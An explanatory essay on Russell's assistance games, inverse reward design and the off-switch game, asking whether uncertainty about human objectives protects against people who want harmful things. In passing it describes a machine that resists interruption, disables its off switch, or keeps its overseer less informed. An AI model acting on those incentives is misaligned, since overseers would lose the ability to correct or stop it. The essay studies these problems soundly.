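# Uncertainty over human objectives and the problem of people who want the wrong thing

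## What does it mean for a machine to be uncertain about what people want?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work towards an objective that people have given them, such as a destination for a route planner or a measure of viewing time for a video site. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this grows more dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people are bad at writing down what they want. He proposes a machine that starts out not knowing the objective of its principal, the person or group it acts for. The machine has objective uncertainty, meaning a probability distribution over what that objective might be. It narrows the distribution by observing the principal, and it accepts correction along the way.

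People misstate their wishes. They also sincerely wish for things that will hurt them or somebody else, and a machine that learns their wishes accurately may learn those too. It is much less clear what Russell's design does about harmful wishes than about misstated ones.

### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it. He traces the idea to a long tradition of thought about rational action, including Aristotle's view that we deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned rational choice into a theory of expected utility, in which an agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest value when weighted by their probabilities. AI researchers adopted this as their account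 of intelligence. A route finder receives a goal and a cost function, and searches for the path to the goal that minimises that function. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way.

The model works well in chess, where the rules define success. Outside such settings, the objective nearly always leaves something out. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human–robot interaction at Stanford, gave an everyday example in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). Most people, if asked what they want from a self-driving car, will say that it should avoid collisions. But a car built around that answer drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh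 has been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

Russell's larger worry is a highly capable machine with a fixed objective. Such a machine has reason to secure its objective in advance by acquiring resources and blocking anyone who might interfere, since it can't finish the job if it is interrupted. The argument depends only on the machine being competent and on people being unable to specify their preferences completely and correctly, so it applies even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious.

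Russell calls the standard model "a mistake" because it borrows its definition of intelligence from the human case. It makes sense to call a person intelligent for achieving her own objectives, but the objectives that matter for a machine are ours. He allows that the standard model survives as a special case, wherever people really can write the whole objective down. The argument is persuasive within its scope, which is the gap between what people want and what the machine pursues. Russell treats what people want as the fixed standard for measuring that failure.

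### Three principles and a game

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles, which he addresses to designers and does not mean as lines of code. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

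Both "preferences" and "behaviour" are broader here than in ordinary speech. A preference is a ranking of whole futures, including uncertain ones, so it covers everything a person might care about, however distant. Russell counts as behaviour people's choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions, and even the artefacts and social structures they have built.

The second principle marks the real break with the standard model. Suppose a machine recommends medical treatments and does not know whether a patient cares more about living longer or about staying out of hospital. If it could never find out, it could average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed objective, as in the standard model. Uncertainty changes what the machine should do only when more evidence can still arrive, because it then has a reason to ask, or to hold off from a step that the patient might turn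 out to hate.

Russell and his colleagues made this precise in a model they now call an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title. The game has two players, a human and a robot, who share the human's reward function. She knows the function and the robot does not, but the robot's whole task is to maximize her reward. The robot starts with a prior, which is a set of possible reward functions with a probability for each, and revises those probabilities as it sees what she does.

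A robot can share a human's reward function without copying her appetites. If it watches her in the morning, it may infer that she wants coffee, and it should then bring her coffee, not start wanting some itself. Because the human knows the robot is learning, she may work a little less efficiently to teach it, for instance by walking it through the steps of making coffee and showing it where the spare supplies are. The robot can also ask what an unfamiliar button does. Teaching and asking both follow from the shared reward, so a designer doesn't have to program them in separately. Under suitable assumptions, the robot's willingness to let the human switch it off also follows from the shared reward.

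In the basic game, the human observes her own reward function exactly and both players see the current state of the world, so she has hardly anything to be wrong about. The model has no measure of what would be good apart from what she wants. Russell points to extensions that cover humans who are imperfectly rational or do not know their own preferences, so researchers in this programme don't believe that real people resemble the human in the simplest game. *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and Russell (2023), acknowledges that an assistance game can malfunction if its designers get its parameters wrong, and that its simplest form ignores the possibility that the technology will change what its users want.

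### Three ways to get a bad result

When a machine acts for a person and the result is bad, the problem may be what she told it, how it interpreted her instructions, or what she wanted.

A *specification error* occurs when the objective or instruction does not match what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell's textbook, in which a designer wants a clean floor but rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for the action of cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to clean up some dirt, dump it out, and clean it up again, for ever.

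In *misinterpretation*, by contrast, the instruction is adequate but the machine interprets it wrongly. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Almost any human colleague would have understood the request.

In a *principal error*, the machine understands what the principal wants, but what she wants is mistaken or harmful. For example, someone might tell a household robot to mix bleach with ammonia because she believes the mixture will clean the bath better. The robot makes exactly the mixture she asked for, which gives off a toxic gas.

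The bleach case is a *factual error* because she wants something only because of a false belief, and would drop the plan if she knew better. The false belief may be about the world, as it is here, or about her own future tastes. A man who loves solitude might have his assistant sign a twenty-year lease on a remote cabin, then tire of solitude after two winters, even though the cabin is just as he expected. Russell raises a related question when he asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two. The question arises even when nobody has made a mistake, since tastes can change in ways that no one could have forecast.

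A person makes an *error of ends* when they have full information and still want the wrong thing. Cruelty is one example, but indifference to other people is surely more common. Critch and Russell draw a similar distinction among the makers of AI systems, based on whether they expected a substantial risk to society. If the makers did not expect one and harm follows, Critch and Russell classify the result as "worse than expected". If the makers foresaw the harm without intending it, and went ahead for profit or influence, the category is "willful indifference", which includes pollution and resource depletion. Intentional harm falls into separate categories.

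This category does not depend on whether ends can be mistaken. Some philosophers would object to the word "error" here because they think only beliefs can be false. They can still agree that some ends are harmful to others, and that a machine that serves those ends will do the harm more efficiently.

These categories sometimes overlap. King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, is a stock example of a misstated objective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use him that way. On this reading, he made a specification error, because he also wanted to go on eating and his wish left that out. One could equally say that he stated his wish correctly but made a factual error about what the golden touch would be like to live with. Both readings seem fair, and many everyday instructions can probably be read both ways, since people tend to leave out whatever they have not foreseen.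 An error of ends is not ambiguous in this way, because the person has no further wish, left out of the instruction, that would have blocked the harm.

Hindsight makes these distinctions even harder to draw. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Because the word is so flexible, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended. A principal who wanted the wrong thing can then claim that the machine misunderstood her. Großmann proposes specifying the target before the outcome is known, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time.

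### Whether principal error counts as misalignment

"Alignment" is the usual name for the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend or value. Whether it covers principal error depends on the definition. Großmann separates two senses of misalignment: a system can depart from a specified target, such as its user's intentions, or it can produce harmful outcomes. A machine that carries out a harmful wish to the letter is misaligned only in the second sense.

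Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, deliberately defines alignment narrowly. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he means "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. When he set out the same idea in 2018, he explicitly separated the problem of getting a machine to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. Under his definition, an assistant that misreads someone's preferences and buys her apples instead of oranges is still aligned, provided it was trying to get her what she wanted. He excluded the other problems because he thought they were less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but a system could fully meet the definition while helping its principal do something terrible.

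*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines alignment more broadly, as building machines that faithfully try to do what we want, and adds in brackets "or what we ought to want them to do". This addition extends alignment to all of principal error and raises the question of who decides what anyone ought to want.

Both the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec list people's harmful requests separately from the model's own failures. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compares the two lists of risks. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions; the new one has third-party manipulation, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the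 framework and lists harm minimisation as a further value. The two will rarely conflict for a well-meaning user with accurate beliefs, but they can in a case of principal error.

### The water manager

Suppose a woman who manages the water supply for a farming district wants bigger harvests. Her AI assistant studies the wells, crops and weather and proposes a pumping plan. The plan will raise harvests, but it may also empty the aquifer, the layer of water-bearing rock that the district and its neighbours depend on.

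Several things could have gone wrong. She may have asked for the largest possible harvest this year when she wanted good harvests for decades, which would be a specification error. Or she may have asked for a plan that stays within a safe yearly limit, and the assistant applied the limit to each well separately, which would be a misinterpretation. In either case she doesn't want the plan and would be glad if someone stopped it.

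Now suppose instead that the assistant has understood her, and that this plan is the one she wants. On one reading she does not know about the danger to the aquifer. She believes that the winter rains refill it every year, as her predecessor always told her, and she would be horrified to learn otherwise. This is a factual error. On the other reading she knows perfectly well. The wells will outlast her time in the job, the villages that will run dry are not in her district, and she does not care. This is an error of ends. (There is an uncomfortable middle, in which a hydrologist's report has been lying on her desk for a month and she has preferred not to open it.)

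On both readings, she looks over the plan, likes it and signs. An assistant built on Russell's principles would start out uncertain about her objective, treat her signature, questions and silences as evidence about what she wants, and let her overrule it. Which of these errors could the assistant catch by being uncertain in this way?

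## How does this uncertainty protect against a badly stated objective?

Uncertainty about the objective protects the water manager from a bad instruction only if it changes what her assistant does. In 2016 and 2017, Russell and his colleagues used a few small mathematical models to show how it could. In these models, the machine treats an instruction as evidence about what the person wants, and it often does better to show the person a plan than to carry it out without asking.

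### The assistance game in symbols

In the formal definition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put everything the robot doesn't know about the human's wishes into one parameter, θ (theta). The shared reward in each round, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ. The human and the robot both know this formula, but only the human knows the value of θ. The other parts are standard in reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Both players also know the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ.

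In each round both players act, and each sees what the other did. The robot then updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

For each possible θ, the robot multiplies its earlier probability by the chance that a human with that θ would have acted as she did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. That chance, P(action | θ), is the human model, and the inference is only as good as that model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the history of play.

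A toy example in their paper shows how this updating works. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and has time to make only two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. When the robot sees two staples, it rules out every θ of 1/3 or more. Its average estimate of θ drops from 1/2 to 1/6, and it makes 90 staples.

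The human can do even better by considering how the robot will interpret her choice. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples, and the robot expects her to make whatever she likes best at that moment. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each item is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

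Solving these games exactly is hard because the robot has to plan ahead while θ stays hidden. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe the general problem as intractable. They identify a class of games in which the robot can work out the human's goal in a single step, provided each player reasons about how the other will interpret an action, and they test the method on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal strategies over many rounds. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he saw assistance games primarily as a tool for analysis. He did not think that building the systems of the time this way would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty weren't good enough.

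### Reading a written objective as evidence

Designers rarely teach a machine by demonstrating the task. They write down an objective and adjust it until the machine behaves well in tests. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defends written objectives as a way for people to ask for behaviour they could never produce by hand. For example, nobody can directly control the motors of a robot arm with seven joints, but a person can specify which points the arm should pass through. Problems arise when the machine treats the written objective as the definitive statement of what the designer wants.

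*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the written objective as one more observation of human behaviour, and interpret it in light of the setting for which the designer wrote it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which she had not considered.

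The method starts from an assumption about Alice. The better an objective makes the robot behave in her tests, judged by what she truly wants, the more likely she is to have written it. In symbols:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected value, under the true objective, of the robot's behavior in the test environment when it follows the written objective, and β measures the designer's skill. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true objectives could have led her to write the one she did.

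Two candidates for Alice's true objective may agree about dirt and grass but disagree about lava. Her tests contained no lava, so V is the same for both, and the objective she wrote is equally good evidence for either. The robot rightly ends up fairly sure about grass and very unsure about lava.

This uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward in effect plans with the average of the candidate objectives, and that average may give lava an acceptable score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot cautious. It drew a sample of candidate objectives, scored each step of a route by the candidate least favourable to it, and chose the route with the best result. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely, and that he fixed it by specifying a point on which all the candidates agree. The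 designer has to supply this point because it determines what the robot falls back on when it is very unsure, and the robot cannot work that out for itself.

The test took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava made up 5 per cent of the test maps. The researchers counted how many runs touched a lava cell. In the easier version, the robot could detect lava but had no reliable score for it. In the harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. The robot that treated the objective as evidence reliably avoided lava in the easier version. In the harder version, it did better than the robot that took the objective literally when Alice fitted her objective directly to the raw readings. Both robots did worse when the objective relied on a classifier that first sorted each cell into dirt,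 grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

This 2017 proof of concept used a simulated designer and a very small world. The robot's caution also makes it avoid good things that nobody mentioned, such as a giant pot of gold. The model treats the designer's errors as random and independent, so it doesn't account for someone who makes the same mistake every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method in that direction.

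This kind of inference could help the water manager. Suppose she told her assistant to maximise the harvest after testing that objective on records from ten wet years, when the aquifer refilled every winter. In those years, an objective that also counted the water level would have led to much the same pumping. The assistant can conclude that her instruction is almost no evidence of how much she cares about the water level. In a dry year, it should therefore prefer a plan that keeps the aquifer safe, or ask her what she wants. Either would protect against the specification error.

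### Why the machine should ask first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined when a robot that already has a plan would still leave the decision to the human. The plan is worth U to her. U may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives the human U.
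- It can ask, by announcing the plan and waiting. If she lets the plan proceed she gets U, and if she switches the robot off she gets 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.

Acting at once represents every way of avoiding human oversight, including disabling the switch. The robot has this option because, as Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP, a model of the incentive to accept oversight has to let the robot refuse it.

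Write π(U) for the chance that the human lets the plan proceed when it is worth U to her. If the robot asks, the expected result is E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The cases in which she stops it contribute nothing. If it doesn't ask, the best it can do is the better of acting and switching off, which is max(E[U], 0). The incentive to ask is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

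A rational human, in this model, lets the plan proceed when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Asking then keeps all the good outcomes and turns all the bad ones into 0. The gain over acting at once comes from the bad outcomes avoided, and the gain over switching off comes from the good outcomes secured. Δ is whichever of the two gains is smaller:

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

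Neither term can be negative, so a robot that faces a rational human never loses by asking. If it gives some probability to a good outcome and some to a bad one, it gains by asking, even when it is highly confident that the plan is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem about the value of information. Free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. It raises the expected value whenever it might change the choice. Here the information is the human's reaction, which reveals whether U is positive or negative.

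The robot has this incentive only if it treats her reaction as informative. If it instead models the switch as going off at random, so that the plan goes ahead with a fixed probability p, then asking is worth pE[U], which is never more than the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who tried to make a robot accept shutdown by modifying its utility function. At best, that approach left the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off.

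In the pumping plan example, the manager has asked for the largest possible harvest, and the assistant can't tell whether she means this year's harvest or good harvests for decades. It gives probability 0.6 to the first reading, under which the plan is worth +4 to her, and 0.4 to the second, under which it is worth −6. Dropping the plan is worth 0. If the assistant acts without asking her, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6, which is also 0. If it asks, she approves the plan under the first reading and stops it under the second, so the expected value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Since neither acting without asking nor switching off is worth more than 0, Δ is 2.4.

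The incentive shrinks as the assistant becomes surer of itself:

| Probability that the plan is worth +4 | Value of acting unasked | Value of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In the row for 0.3, the best alternative to asking is to switch off, so Δ is 1.2 rather than 4.2. At 99 per cent confidence, the assistant still has a reason to ask, but only a slight one. The protection is therefore weakest when the assistant is confident but wrong, which is when the manager needs it.

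Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to ask but less valuable to the human, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. They acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs from them, and decide for itself.

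*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers what happens when the human and the robot observe different things. If the robot's observations are only a degraded version of the human's, it can always defer to her. But if each has private information, the robot's best choice may be to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational, because she would have to decide without the facts that only the robot has. Surprisingly, giving the human better information can make the robot ask less often. The manager's assistant has studied far more well data than she has, so the simple theorem does not directly apply to it.

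A machine might also learn when to ask without being uncertain about the human's reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case with a single decision, but in its broader model the incentive to ask comes from a reward structure that the machine learns.

### People who choose imperfectly

The theorem's rational human always stops a bad plan and never stops a good one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any robot beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find the 2017 treatment artificial. Its irrational human minimises her own utility, which is an odd way to model someone who gets tired or runs out of time.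 Its robot also never learns about her preferences, although learning them is the point of an assistance game.

The restatement uses a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. The human's message is a record of her choices between pairs of options. From this record, the robot uses a statistical model to learn a probability distribution over her utility function, with a best guess and a margin of error. It can then adopt a new option, leave things as they are, or defer to her. In the running example, an employee of an online shop has to decide whether to refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it.

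The human in this version has bounded rationality, meaning that she chooses sensibly within the limits of her abilities. She struggles to tell apart options that she values almost equally. When two options are equally good, she picks one at random, and as the gap between them widens, she becomes almost certain to pick the better one. Benavoli and colleagues also analyse a variant in which she can say that she cannot tell the options apart.

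*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms the earlier theorem that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. When the human's rationality is bounded, a robot that is certain of her utility function never does best by deferring in the main version of the model, because asking her can only introduce mistakes. If the robot is uncertain, deferring is optimal when the value of what it could learn from her choice outweighs the harm her mistakes may do. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the robot to accept her supervision.

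Benavoli and colleagues checked the main result in 1,000 simulations. Each time, the robot received 30 noisy choices and had to decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that reduced the evidence to a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution did. It made little difference which of three methods they used to compute the distribution. This matters in practice because many machine learning systems produce only a single estimate. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

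Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for taking up the human's attention. With this penalty, a robot that is certain of her utility function never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot asks only if the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. If the penalty for interrupting the water manager is 0.1 on the scale used above, an assistant that is 99 per cent confident will act without asking her, since asking would gain only 0.06. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for asking. That is sensible, though a manager who gets forty such questions a day may find the advice hard to follow.

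### Whose reward the guarantees count

Like the basic assistance game, all these models use the human's own reward function to evaluate the machine. In inverse reward design, the true objective is the one the designer had in mind. In the off-switch game, U is the plan's value to the human, and in the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the robot receives the utility the human gets from whichever option takes effect. The algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* also aim at a common reward that depends on the human's private preferences.

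Uncertainty in these models is uncertainty about what a person wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises assistance games because they can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not doubt about whether a utility function is the right way to describe her values at all. Benavoli and colleagues note that researchers in the field take for granted that robots should maximise human utilities, and they adopt this view for their analysis without endorsing it.

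The theorem guarantees that asking a rational manager never makes the expected outcome worse for her, by her own measure. The −6 in the example is the loss she would suffer if she wanted the wells to last. The neighbouring villages' wells count only as far as she cares about them.

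## What happens when the person really does want the wrong thing?

If the water manager cares nothing for the neighbouring villages, a plan that dries out their wells can get a perfect score in every one of these models. So can a plan she likes only because she believes, wrongly, that the winter rains refill the aquifer. The worry that a machine of this kind inherits its principal's mistakes comes down to a short argument:

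1. The machine succeeds to the extent that it scores well on the human's own reward function.
2. The more evidence the machine gathers, the closer it comes to what she wants, including anything that is wrong with it.
3. She stops a plan only if she judges it to be bad, and her judgement rests on the same mistaken wish or belief.
4. So when she wants the wrong thing, neither the machine's learning nor her off switch protects anyone from it.

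The conclusion follows if the premises hold. They hold rather better for errors of ends than for factual errors.

### Her reward function is the measure of success

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game, the robot's payoff is "exactly the human's actual reward", so the human's reward function cannot be wrong. One could write a second function for the good of the whole district, but it would not affect the robot's choices.

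Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe her as a "full information agent" and use the assumption that she knows this function perfectly to make the game exponentially easier to solve. This also allowed them to relax the assumption that she acts rationally, so in their version she may choose badly, but she still can't be wrong about what she wants.

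Later work keeps the same measure. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Russell co-wrote, scores the human and the assistant by their "assistance regret", the gap between the reward they collected and a benchmark based on the best pair of strategies in hindsight, both calculated from the human's private preferences. Those preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. The paper proves that learning has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to the interaction. If a manager wants the aquifer drained and it is drained as efficiently as possible, that adds nothing to the regret.

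Russell calls the machines he wants "provably beneficial". In slides from one of his talks, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he uses the term in a theorem about the off-switch model, where "beneficial" means beneficial by the human's own measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds a similar assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative learning under uncertainty and training on human ratings, which all treat people's preferences as a single objective whose authority does not change over time.

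However, the measure need not be one person's preferences. In a New York Times essay, Russell (2019) wrote that the machine's objectives lie in "all eight billion of us" and in generations not yet born. A machine that served all these people would take the villagers' wells into account whether or not the manager did. The argument therefore applies to any wish of hers only if the machine works for her alone. If the machine works for everyone, the argument is limited to mistakes that most people share. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, by a reader of *Human Compatible*, suggests factory farming and indifference to climate change as examples. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even coherent human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction.

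### More evidence brings the machine closer to the wish

If the assistant has a good human model and sees many of the manager's decisions, Bayes' rule will concentrate its probabilities on her actual preferences. If she gives no weight to the villages, the assistant will become more confident of this as she signs more plans.

This kind of learning can separate what she said from what she wants, because the two predict different behaviour. But it can't show whether what she wants would be good, because her wanting the plan predicts the same signature whether the plan is good or terrible.

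False beliefs cause a different problem. The assistant in the basic game assumes that the manager knows what the pumping will do to the aquifer. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent confident that she cares about future harvests. It estimates that a manager who cared would sign such a plan one time in a hundred, and that one who didn't care would always sign. After she signs, its confidence that she cares falls to about 8 per cent. She does care, but she has never seen the well data. Here more evidence takes the assistant further from what she really wants, and it mistakes her factual error for a wrong goal.

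### The person at the switch is the person who is mistaken

The robot's incentive to defer in the off-switch game depends partly on how well the human's choices match her own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where they may not match, in which a toddler rides to preschool alone in a self-driving car. The car should keep its off switch away from her, because she might press it for no good reason even though she would be better off arriving. The manager, however, chooses exactly in accordance with her preferences, so by the game's standard the assistant has no reason to discount her approval.

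The usual way of allowing for human error does not change this, because it treats errors as occasional and as happening when little is at stake. The manager is wrong about the biggest decision of her career, and she would make the same choice every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch is useful because the human may know some crucial fact that the robot lacks. But in the pumping case, the manager controls the switch without knowing the crucial fact, which the assistant does know.

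The check would work better if someone else, such as a regulator or the villages downstream, could also stop the plan. For harm that comes from "willful indifference", Critch and Russell look mainly to industry norms, professional codes, regulators and law. They also tell a story in which an outside check fails. A company's automated testing system detects that the company gains users when its users create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, and one gets an outside body to carry out an ethics audit. The auditors can't make sense of the system, so they find no fault and the company carries on.

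### What the plan is worth once the aquifer counts

The earlier numbers for the pumping plan, with a 0.6 probability that the manager would approve it, can show how much of the danger asking removes. Suppose we add a second measure that counts the aquifer and everyone who depends on it, and that in half of the cases where she would approve, the plan empties the aquifer and is worth −10 by that measure instead of +4.

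| Case | Probability | Value to her | Value once the aquifer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves a sound plan | 0.3 | +4 | +4 |
| She approves a plan that empties the aquifer | 0.3 | +4 | −10 |
| She rejects the plan | 0.4 | −6 | −6 |

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected value by the second measure is 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 6, which is −4.2. If it asks, she stops the plans she dislikes and the last term disappears, leaving −1.8. If only the sound plans went ahead, the result would be +1.2.

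| What happens | By her measure | Once the aquifer counts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts without asking | 0 | −4.2 |
| The assistant asks her | +2.4 | −1.8 |
| Only sound plans go ahead | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| The assistant drops the plan | 0 | 0 |

Asking removes the 2.4 of expected loss that comes from specification error and leaves the 3.0 that comes from principal error. An assistant that knew her wishes perfectly would also score −1.8, because it would carry out exactly the plans she would have approved.

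Asking her scores worse than dropping the plan on the second measure. The off-switch theorem still holds, but only on her measure. An assistant that used the second measure and could not improve her judgement would leave the pumps off without consulting her. An assistant that let only the sound plans through would score 1.2 lower on her measure than one that asked, so she would have some reason to call it defective.

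### If she did not know

Suppose the manager mistakenly believes that the aquifer refills every winter. The assistant can show her the well data. If she understands and believes it, she will reject the plans that empty the aquifer and approve the others, which raises the result from −1.8 to +1.2 and recovers the whole 3.0. The assistant doesn't have to overrule her or serve any values but her own, because she would have valued the rejected plans at −10 herself if she had known the facts.

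The basic assistance game doesn't allow for this conversation, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* does. In one of its examples, a human wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly, with a payoff of -1, while new code on the old version crashes the computer, with a payoff of -5. All four combinations are equally likely.

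If the assistant always asks but can't tell her which code it has, the best they can expect is 1. They can expect 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because she then knows from its question that the code is new. If it could tell her which code it had, they would run the code only when it matched and get 2.

The paper proves that when both players act optimally, extra information or communication never lowers their shared payoff. If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, at least one optimal arrangement leaves the decision to her. So when she is wrong about a fact, the natural remedy is for the assistant to tell her everything relevant and then defer.

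This gets harder when communication is limited. Allowing the assistant one more message can change it from always asking to almost never asking. The paper also considers a human who ignores what the assistant's question implies and decides as if it had not asked. Giving this human more information can make the outcome worse, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep her less informed. A manager with a full inbox is probably more like this human than like the ideal player.

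### If she did not care

If she already knows that the villages will run dry, she will read the well data, agree with it and still sign, so showing it to her leaves the result at −1.8.

The assistant may not know which of these managers it is dealing with. Let k be the probability that she is merely uninformed. Warning her recovers 3.0k on average, so the expected result is −1.8 + 3.0k, which is better than dropping the plan only if k is above 0.6. The assistant should warn her in any case, since a warning takes little effort. But how well a policy of warning people and then deferring to them works depends on how many of them are merely uninformed, rather than wanting the wrong thing.

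The manager who leaves the hydrologist's report unopened falls somewhere in between. The facts would probably change her mind, which is why she avoids them.

### Whether there is a true wish to find

So far the argument has assumed that the manager has a definite reward function, good or bad. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts this in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*. In his view, people have partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each one. These preferences are simplifications that make sense in ordinary situations. A "true" reward function would have to be synthesized from them, so the person can't already know it.

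Armstrong imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says they want money, and confirms it when the AI asks whether they are sure. An AI that assumes people know their own reward function would accept this answer and set about maximising money, with disastrous results. An AI that assumes people have only partial models would ask more questions. It might ask how they would feel about having a great deal of money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them. Armstrong thinks the usual assumption is harmless in many settings but disastrous when pushed to the extreme. He also admits that the synthesis may fail.

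It would be useful for the assistant to ask the manager whether she would still want bigger harvests if they lasted six years and the wells then ran dry. Both she and the assistant might learn something from her answer. Asking her to confirm her request a second time would be useless, because she is quite sure that she wants bigger harvests.

Armstrong's objection complicates the inheritance argument. If she has no settled wish, the assistant can't get steadily closer to it by gathering more evidence, and what it eventually learns will depend partly on the questions it asks. Those questions could help her think, or they could lead her to whichever answer is easiest to satisfy, and the basic model provides no way to tell the two apart.

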